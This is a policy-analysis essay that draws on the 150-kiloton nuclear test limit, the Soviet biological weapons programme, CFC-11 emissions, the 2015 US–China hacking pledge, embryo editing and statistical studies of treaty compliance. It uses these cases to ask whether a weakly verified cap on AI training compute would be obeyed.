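An explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.20 and one of 300 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.44. Doubling the yield adds only 0.24, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield.

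American analysts had based their formula on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath Shagan River transmits it well. Sykes puts the resulting difference at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude for explosions in the same type of rock. If analysts overlooked a difference of 0.35, they would read a legal explosion of 150 kilotons as:

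150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.79) = about 416 kilotons

A 1965 test had already revealed this problem. The United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for the difference in geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the administration of adopting the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, since tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now appeared legal. But government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for the geology.

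The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method used. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed it.

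A country that obeyed the limit but tested close to it would produce this pattern. Analysts usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. With that much error, if a country tested 20 bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more.

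The Office of Technology Assessment also showed why the error did not let states cheat freely. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less. If the errors were independent, the chance that two such explosions would both look legal was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. A state could not know in advance which way the error would go, and a 300-kiloton explosion might measure 450. An error that affected every test at a site in the same way could help a state cheat, but analysts could correct for most of it by using explosions of known size at that site.

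In September 1988 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure an explosion at Shagan River. The shock wave crushed and shortened a cable they had placed in a hole near the bomb, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Sykes cites a New York Times report that the Americans measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet scientists 122. Both figures were consistent with his seismic formulas. Yields that Soviet scientists later published for some older tests also fitted his results. The largest underground explosion he found at Shagan River was 193 kilotons, in 1973, before the treaty.

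In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ruled out any major Soviet violation. It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, and it doubted that slight breaches would have had any military purpose.

### Why inspectors came so late

The two governments had expected some accidental breaches, because nobody can predict a new bomb's yield exactly. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for talks about them. Van der Vink and Paine say people called this the "whoops" clause.

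The original treaty also required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have made the seismic estimates more accurate. But this exchange would happen only after ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because it doubted the estimates. The data did not arrive until June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. Earlier delivery might not have resolved the doubts, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

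Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real dispute was about whether to limit testing at all, and that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. The standard of proof also rose. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American officials had accepted estimates accurate to within a factor of about 2.5 in 1974. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy claimed for the cable method that the Reagan administration was promoting.

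A new protocol in June 1990 finally gave each country the right to inspect the other's test sites. Inspectors could examine the site of any test above 35 kilotons, and for tests above 50 kilotons they could measure the shock wave and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate committee thought the Soviet Union might still be able to hide a 300-kiloton test by setting it off in a huge cavity, but digging one would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

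The Senate approved the treaty on September 25, 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

The cap's effect on testing is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had tested underground at up to about 3,000 kilotons before the treaty, and then stopped tests of that size. Sykes and colleagues, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, used one type of seismic wave to estimate the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. Their estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. The largest tests would probably not have clustered so closely around the limit if it had made no difference.

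But neither country gave up much. Large tests in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, and more accurate missiles made very powerful warheads less useful. Scientists also got better at predicting a large bomb's yield from smaller tests. The two countries carried out almost 500 underground tests in the 14 years before ratification and went on developing new weapons.

A small nuclear test can help confirm that a large bomb will work, and AI developers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, so they might be able to get around a compute cap in a similar way. But a small training run does not produce the large model, so a developer that wanted that model would still have to train it or find another method.

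The bigger difference is that a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. If outsiders could estimate the size of a training run to within a factor of two, they would nearly always recognise a run at twice the cap, but only if they knew it had taken place. Nuclear cheating was also easier to detect because a new weapon usually needs several tests. A single forbidden training run might be enough, since the developer could copy the finished model as often as it liked.

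### The secret Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, so a laboratory may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no numerical limit that anyone could check. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

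Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made civilian medicines as a cover for weapons work. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that its factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tons of anthrax in a war.

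In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Later research showed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

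The United States behaved very differently, but the convention required little change from it. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the country's nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. American forces then destroyed their stocks. This looks like a selection effect, since the United States had chosen its policy before promising other countries that it would follow it. The promise may still have made it harder for later presidents to reverse the policy.

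American conduct was also questionable at times. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. In 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had copied a Soviet germ bomb and used commercial equipment to build a small plant that could produce germs. Officials called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it went too far. These activities were far smaller than the Soviet programme.

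Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that the American programme had ended. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, has claimed that the FBI encouraged the mistake by using double agents to send Moscow false reports of a secret programme. If Garthoff is right, the reports gave the Soviet Union a reason to arm, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had given the United States one. Inspectors would have made such a deception much harder.

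Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections to the convention, but the talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Daley points out that the difficulty of telling weapons work from ordinary biology was only part of the problem. Governments also argued about commercial secrets, defence research and export controls.

A secret training run would be harder to equip than a germ laboratory. Bacteria multiply by themselves and ordinary factories already own fermenters, whereas a developer needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. But the Soviet programme shows the risk of relying too much on leaks. Tens of thousands of people took part, yet foreign governments lacked firm proof for about 15 years. Many participants knew only their own part of the work, and anyone who talked risked severe punishment.

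### What separated the cases

The Soviet Union complied with the 150-kiloton limit, or came very close, in the same years that it broke the ban on biological weapons. It was equally secretive about both and allowed no foreign inspectors at either kind of site until near the end of that period, so the character of its government cannot by itself explain why it kept one limit and broke the other. Japan likewise kept to its number of battleships while building overweight cruisers.

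| Limit | What rivals could see | Gain from cheating | What remained legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of battleships | Years of construction | A stronger fleet | Carriers and more cruisers |
| Weight of warships | The ship, but not its exact weight | A slightly better ship | Any ship within the limit |
| Pause in nuclear tests | Any explosion in the atmosphere | New warhead designs | Design work and preparations |
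| 150-kiloton cap | Every large explosion and its rough size | A full test of a large warhead | Smaller tests |
| Ban on biological weapons | Very little | A weapon the rival had given up | Vaccines and defensive research |

Governments cheated most on the limits that rivals were least able to monitor. But ease of monitoring does not fully explain why they complied, because the limits that were easiest to monitor also tended to be ones that governments could accept. American officials chose the 150-kiloton cap partly because it would not hurt their weapons programme. A lower cap might have made both sides more tempted to cheat, and nobody knows whether seismic monitoring would then have deterred them. The 1958 testing pause is better evidence that states will give up something valuable on trust, although it was also the shortest-lived of these arrangements.

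Domestic openness affected how governments cheated and how long they could hide it. Congress, the press and a Senate investigation exposed several questionable American programmes. Soviet citizens had no such institutions until the late 1980s. By 1990 the Senate committee listed an "increasingly open and anti-nuclear Soviet press and society" among the reasons Soviet leaders would hesitate to cheat. A compute cap between the United States and China would begin with a similar imbalance in openness.

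AI may differ most from all these cases in how much a country could gain by cheating. An extra battleship or a test at 300 kilotons would not have let one side dominate the other. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both countries accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. The nuclear cap is therefore a useful guide only if a lead in AI would be temporary.

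Navies that could still legally build cruisers and scientists who could still legally test smaller bombs had less reason to cheat, but they also had to change less. AI developers would have unusually good alternatives under a compute cap, such as improving their algorithms or running models longer on each question. They would therefore find the cap easier to obey, even with poor checks, but they would also be freer to pursue the abilities it was meant to prevent.

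## Have weakly checked agreements changed what companies and scientists do?

Governments owned the battleships and bombs that those treaties limited, so they could comply by giving orders to their own forces. A compute cap would mostly restrain companies and researchers, who might break a promise that their government means to keep. Three agreements were meant to restrain companies or scientists with little outside checking: the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial hacking, and the scientific consensus against editing the genes of future children.

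### The return of CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, each country reports its own production of ozone-destroying chemicals to a secretariat that has no inspectors. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, explains that developing countries got later deadlines and money from a fund that industrialised countries pay into. Industrialised countries were to stop making CFCs by 1995 and developing countries, including China, by 2010.

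Manufacturers used one of these chemicals, a gas called CFC-11, to make insulating foam. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so emissions continue after production stops but should gradually fall. According to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), emissions fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012.

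After 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the air at remote measuring stations fell only half as fast as before, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that arrive from eastern Asia each autumn.

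Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, though changes in winds might account for up to half of the increase. They doubted that old foam was the source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. More recent modelling suggests that old products may explain more of the increase than Montzka's team thought.

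In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They simulated how the weather carried the gas and found that emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the source of the remaining increase, and Yang notes that few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

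### Who was making it, and why they stopped

The air measurements could not identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent researchers posing as buyers. Its *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence against 18 companies in ten provinces. The group had contacted only 25 companies, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*.

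Traders told EIA that most Chinese foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. Yang describes how this might have happened. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and the next year it began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, which became more expensive. Small underground plants supplied the CFC-11, and other firms mixed it into a liquid that they sold to foam makers. Inspectors concentrated on about 50 large chemical producers and rarely checked the many small companies that made foam.

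At a meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates called EIA's accusations baseless. By November they admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak", and officials had begun a national crackdown. China's own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes three hidden factories, one behind a seafood workshop. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018, tested products from 394 and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000).

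China also monitored production of the raw material. Most CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, which 16 Chinese plants produced as a by-product. From June 2019, officials took turns watching all 16 plants every day, and the ministry required each plant to install a meter. Other chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production.

The emissions soon fell. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, give these averages:

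| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2018 | 69,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 |

Each of the three emissions figures could be off by about 10,000 tonnes, but most of that error would move all three in the same direction. Emissions were 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall since 2014–2017. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped rising and falling with the other gases from Asia, which still rose and fell together. All this happened before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere was the likely cause.

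The inspections alone can hardly explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Hidden production averaged an estimated 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than the extra emissions, because foam traps much of the gas. The inspectors found 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three factories, less than 0.2% of a year's production even at the low end of that range. They either missed most of the producers or arrived after those producers had shut down. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had already fallen a year or two earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the scandal broke.

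The threat of punishment from abroad was mild. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reported that the treaty's members would wait for independent proof before taking punitive action, and Yang says China avoided any formal penalty. But Japan warned that it might be hard to keep paying into the fund if a recipient was still producing CFCs. Yang thinks reputation mattered too. China sent senior officials to public events about the ozone layer and even invited EIA to one.

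The main threat to the companies was punishment by their own government, but enforcement had been weak for years. According to China Daily, officials had uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes, without noticing how large the trade had become. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* reports that the company in that case was fined $100,000 and lost $200,000 in profits. China raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

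The agreement itself also made a difference. Foam makers returned to CFC-11 when the substitute became expensive, which suggests that the ban had kept at least some of them from using it. The agreement also gave other countries a standard to hold China to and a meeting where they could do so. The improvement seems to have lasted for at least one related gas, since *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) finds that China's phase-out of CFC-12 has succeeded. But Yang reports that scientists have since detected unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, and that China is again suspected.

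### The promise to stop commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies an advantage. They did not rule out ordinary espionage, so the same break-in could be allowed or forbidden depending on what the hackers meant to do with the files. They agreed to hold regular talks about cybercrime and set up a hotline, but the deal gave neither government a way to check whether the other was complying.

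Private security companies provided most of the public evidence, because they investigate break-ins for their clients. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American company FireEye counted the networks broken into by 72 groups that it believed were in China or worked for Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

FireEye did not regard the agreement as the main cause of the fall of more than 80%. It dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met.

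American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly used what the hackers stole. At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington less than two weeks later, and the agreement followed in September. China may have made the agreement to avoid sanctions.

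Xi was also reorganising the armed forces. He wanted tighter control over military hackers, some of whom were suspected of stealing for private clients, and at the end of 2015 he moved many cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. These changes could have reduced break-ins even if Obama had made no threats.

The hackers may instead have become harder to catch. FireEye described the remaining operations as more focused and still successful. A security company can count only the break-ins it finds, and it finds fewer when intruders are more careful. Some of the work later appeared to move from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally more skilled.

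CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement, starting the day after the announcement. The attempts did not prove a violation, because CrowdStrike could not show what the hackers would have done with any files they took.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the hacking violated China's commitment. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from American goodwill, and the United States had more reason to publicise its complaints.

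It is therefore hard to credit the agreement with much of the decline. It may have helped in late 2015 by making clear to Chinese officials which kind of theft would bring sanctions, and China repeated the promise to Britain and at the G20. But China would also have lost less than it seemed by giving up commercial theft, because its hackers could still spy for military and political purposes, and any company could benefit if the stolen files reached it.

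### Three edited children

Agreements among scientists are even weaker, because a scientist who rejects them has made no commitment. In December 2015, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. Some countries already prohibited this by law. In 2003, China's health ministry had told fertility clinics not to do it, but its rules carried no criminal penalty.

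In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells. A third child was born to another couple the next year.

Several scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. His former doctoral adviser, Michael Deem of Rice University, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when some of the couples gave their consent, though Deem's lawyers later denied that he took part in the research. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he remained an adviser until after the births became public.

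Three Stanford researchers had also discussed the idea with He. Two of them, William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus, said they had tried to talk him out of it. A Stanford inquiry cleared all three of misconduct. But none of the people who knew alerted the public. Some had promised confidentiality, and it was not obvious whom they should have told in China. The story came out when a journalist at MIT Technology Review found He's entry in an online register of clinical trials.

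Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and organised the work himself to avoid supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

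Other scientists seem to have held back. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and as far as anyone knows he never started a pregnancy. By late 2025, nobody besides He Jiankui had publicly announced the birth of an edited child.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks. An edited child would look like any other, so a clinic could keep a birth secret if the parents agreed. People also had little reason to break the rules. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and fertility clinics can wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV. Most scientists would probably have avoided such a risky experiment without any agreement, so the agreement probably explains only part of the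 record.

He Jiankui's case also shows that concern for reputation can encourage scientists to break a limit as well as deter them. He expected the announcement to make him famous as a pioneer and had hired a publicist. Instead, almost every scientist who commented condemned him, and his university dismissed him. The reaction was probably a stronger warning to other researchers than the summit's statement had been.

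Money may weaken the restraint. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries that permit embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, plans to begin with animals. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025, and both said they would establish safety first. That year, three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests they no longer trusted the informal consensus to hold.

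Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Investors can still fund the early research in the United States and hope to find another country that will allow the pregnancies. A developer could similarly plan a training run in one country and rent the chips in another that had not agreed to the limit on training runs.

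### What would restrain an AI developer

The government's attitude to the violation matters most. Chinese foam makers were breaking a rule that their government had accepted and had little reason to abandon, so exposing them was enough to prompt a crackdown. The hackers were allegedly working for the state, and exposing them led to denials. If an American or Chinese developer secretly broke a compute cap against its government's wishes, a rival that passed on good evidence might well get the training run stopped. The same evidence would achieve much less if the government had ordered the run.

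But good evidence of a forbidden training run would be harder to find than evidence of CFC-11 production. CFC-11 drifts around the world, so scientists in Hawaii could detect production in China without anyone's permission, whereas a training run leaves no such trace. Even with a gas that anyone could sample, more than five years passed between the first increase in emissions and the published warning, and a developer could finish many forbidden runs in that time.

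Discovering the emissions late was still useful for the ozone layer because the damage builds up slowly. Montzka and colleagues think the world will have avoided any long delay in the ozone layer's recovery if the fall in emissions lasts. If a forbidden training run were discovered late, however, the developer would still have its model.

Few companies make AI chips or train large models, so a government enforcing a cap could supervise AI training much more closely than foam making. Parties to the ozone treaty were late to find a similar advantage. Thousands of small firms could make foam, but only 16 Chinese plants produced the raw material, and China could watch them all.

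The United States could also threaten China with penalties, as it did with the sanctions that Obama prepared in 2015. But it already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so it can't threaten to start doing so. It could offer to relax the restrictions while China kept to the cap and threaten to restore them if China exceeded it, although this would give China more chips with which to cheat.

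Foam makers and couples who wanted healthy children had legal alternatives, and developers would have legal alternatives to very large training runs. But those alternatives would have to remain good enough for developers to prefer them to cheating. The cheating with CFC-11 apparently began when the substitute became scarce and expensive. If states kept lowering the cap on training runs, the legal alternatives would become less attractive and developers would be more tempted to break the cap.

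Reputation would probably restrain a famous AI company more than an obscure foam maker, because the AI company needs customers, investors and staff who could leave for a competitor. But that restraint depends on what those people think of the offence. Geneticists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether very large training runs are dangerous at all, so if a developer were caught breaking a cap, many of its peers might admire the model.

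## What do studies of many treaties find?

Battleships, foam factories and edited embryos are only three cases, and the outcome of each depended partly on circumstances that a compute cap would not share. Political scientists have also compared many countries and treaties statistically to test whether signing changes what states do. Their main difficulty is working out what the signers would have done without signing.

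### Nine out of ten

Suppose ten states sign a treaty and nine comply. If eight of those nine would have behaved the same way without it, the treaty changed the conduct of one state in ten. If all nine would have, it changed nothing, even though the compliance rate is still 90%.

Comparing the signers with states that stayed out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten other states refuse to sign, and three of them happen to behave as the treaty requires anyway:

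gap between the two groups = 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points

effect of the treaty on its signers = 90% − 80% = 10 percentage points

The other 50 points are the selection effect, because the states that signed were already more inclined to behave that way. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Sick people would take it and healthy people wouldn't, so a difference in their health afterwards might come from the disease rather than the drug. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, which nobody can do with countries and treaties.

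### Managing breaches or punishing them

In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. They therefore wanted parties to solve breaches together, through consultation, money, technical help and better information.

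They also had practical objections to punishment. Sanctions work mainly against weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone. Retaliating for a minor violation can destroy an agreement. Both objections apply to a compute cap, since neither the United States nor China is weak, and either could end the agreement by retaliating.

But Chayes and Chayes's approach gives little support for a weakly verified cap, because it relies on openness. They thought a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate violator even without sanctions, since discovery reduces what the violator can expect to gain. Weak verification removes much of that deterrent.

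Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but think most treaties require little of their members. They give the example of a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in one that has not. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that they will find easy to keep.

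Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more punishment the others must threaten. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the example and assume that retaliation follows any violation. Deep cuts would be even harder to sustain if a state could cheat unnoticed.

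The depth of a compute cap would change over time. Suppose the largest training run on the day of signing is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would otherwise grow fourfold every year. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrict nobody for the first six months. After two years, developers would want runs of 8 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the limit. Compliance might be excellent in the first six months only because the cap had not yet required anything, and governments might wrongly conclude that enforcement was unnecessary.

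Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude, because it relies on guessing what states would have done without the treaty. Their argument still fits the Soviet germ programme better than the management view does, because a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people could not have been accidental. The Chinese foam factories fit both views, because the companies broke the rules deliberately but the government also lacked an adequate system for finding them.

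### Do promises to the IMF bind governments?

Statisticians have studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty especially closely. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. A government short of foreign currency may be tempted to break this promise by stopping its citizens from buying dollars.

In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26% of the years observed if they had accepted the IMF's Article VIII, and in 76% if they had not. After accounting for economic conditions such as growth and currency reserves, she still found that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

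von Stein suspected that much of this was selection. The IMF usually encouraged a country to accept Article VIII only after the country had removed most or all of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years just before they did so. In the last four years before signing, they already behaved much like countries that had signed.

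Some of their reasons would not appear in economic data. A new finance minister who believed in free markets, for example, might both lift the restrictions and accept Article VIII. Von Stein therefore estimated which countries would sign, and then separately estimated how likely signers and non-signers were to impose restrictions. Her method allowed unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions, and she found a strong correlation among signers. She then calculated how an average non-signer would have behaved if it had signed.

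With this method, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening, because joining takes so much effort that governments that do not intend to comply stay out.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and change how they behave. Such a government may later face a crisis that makes it want to break the treaty, and having signed gives it a reason to try harder to comply. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the improvement.

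They also found a technical fault in von Stein's method. One of her variables identified countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, which prevents the model from producing a reliable estimate. When they reran her model with and without its correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect was less than four points lower with the correction in each of the first two years. Most of the difference between her result and Simmons's original one came from other choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

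Simmons and Hopkins then used a different method, matching. They tried to pair each of 66 countries that had signed with one that had not signed but had imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years. The two countries also had to be similar in other ways, such as their economies and their openness to foreign capital, which they treated as a sign of political will. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signers.

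| Estimate | Fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple gap between signers and others | 50 points |
| Simmons's original study | up to 27 points |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, by matching | 24 points in the year after signing |

The true figure for the last estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43 points. Matching also can't rule out hidden differences between countries that look alike. It seems likely that signing had some effect of its own, at least for a year or two, and that the simple comparison greatly exaggerates it.

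Even the more optimistic result concerns a promise that is fairly easy to check. An importer whose bank refuses to sell him dollars learns of the restriction immediately, and the IMF consults its members every year. A government that broke a compute cap in secret would have less reason to worry about its reputation.

### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to summarise all the statistical research on whether treaties work. According to a co-author interviewed in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and these covered 53 treaties.

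The researchers sorted the treaties into six groups: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five groups had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. In the studies, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it to win diplomatic approval and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

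Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that the team linked to better results was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's organisation. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no clear difference. This supports Downs's side of the dispute and is a reason to doubt an agreement that would depend mainly on declarations.

But the comparison has a selection problem of its own. States may accept sanctions only in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also add reporting requirements to treaties they expect members to break, which would make transparency look useless. The quality of the reporting matters too. Countries' own assessments are the main way of monitoring the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*,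 a 2025 article, calls them unreliable because governments can manipulate them. Reports by inspectors might achieve more than self-reporting by governments.

The management view still has supporters. Foster and Voigt (2024) argue in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that there may be better ways than legal proceedings to bring countries back into compliance, and point to the compliance bodies set up under many treaties. According to the 2025 article on the pandemic agreement, countries can be brought to respect even non-binding rules. Neither disproves the result on enforcement, because that result is an average across many treaties, and some of them may work well without sanctions.

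Poirier and Hoffman also report two findings relevant to a deal between a few powers. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to work better, possibly because a text that many governments must approve becomes weaker. Treaties also had larger effects immediately after signing than at ratification or entry into force. But a compute cap's first effect might be harmful, since developers could rush to finish large runs before the cap began, as both superpowers rushed to test large bombs before the 150-kiloton limit.

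The synthesis provides little evidence about arms control between two rivals because it covered only treaties among more than two countries. That excludes the 150-kiloton limit and would exclude a compute cap signed by the United States and China alone. The synthesis also acknowledges that some treaties may seem ineffective because too few rigorous studies exist. To combine studies of such different subjects, it converted each result into a statistic that compares the estimated effect with its margin of error. This statistic helps show whether treaties had an effect, but not how much they changed conduct, so it cannot be translated into a percentage of training runs that a cap would prevent.

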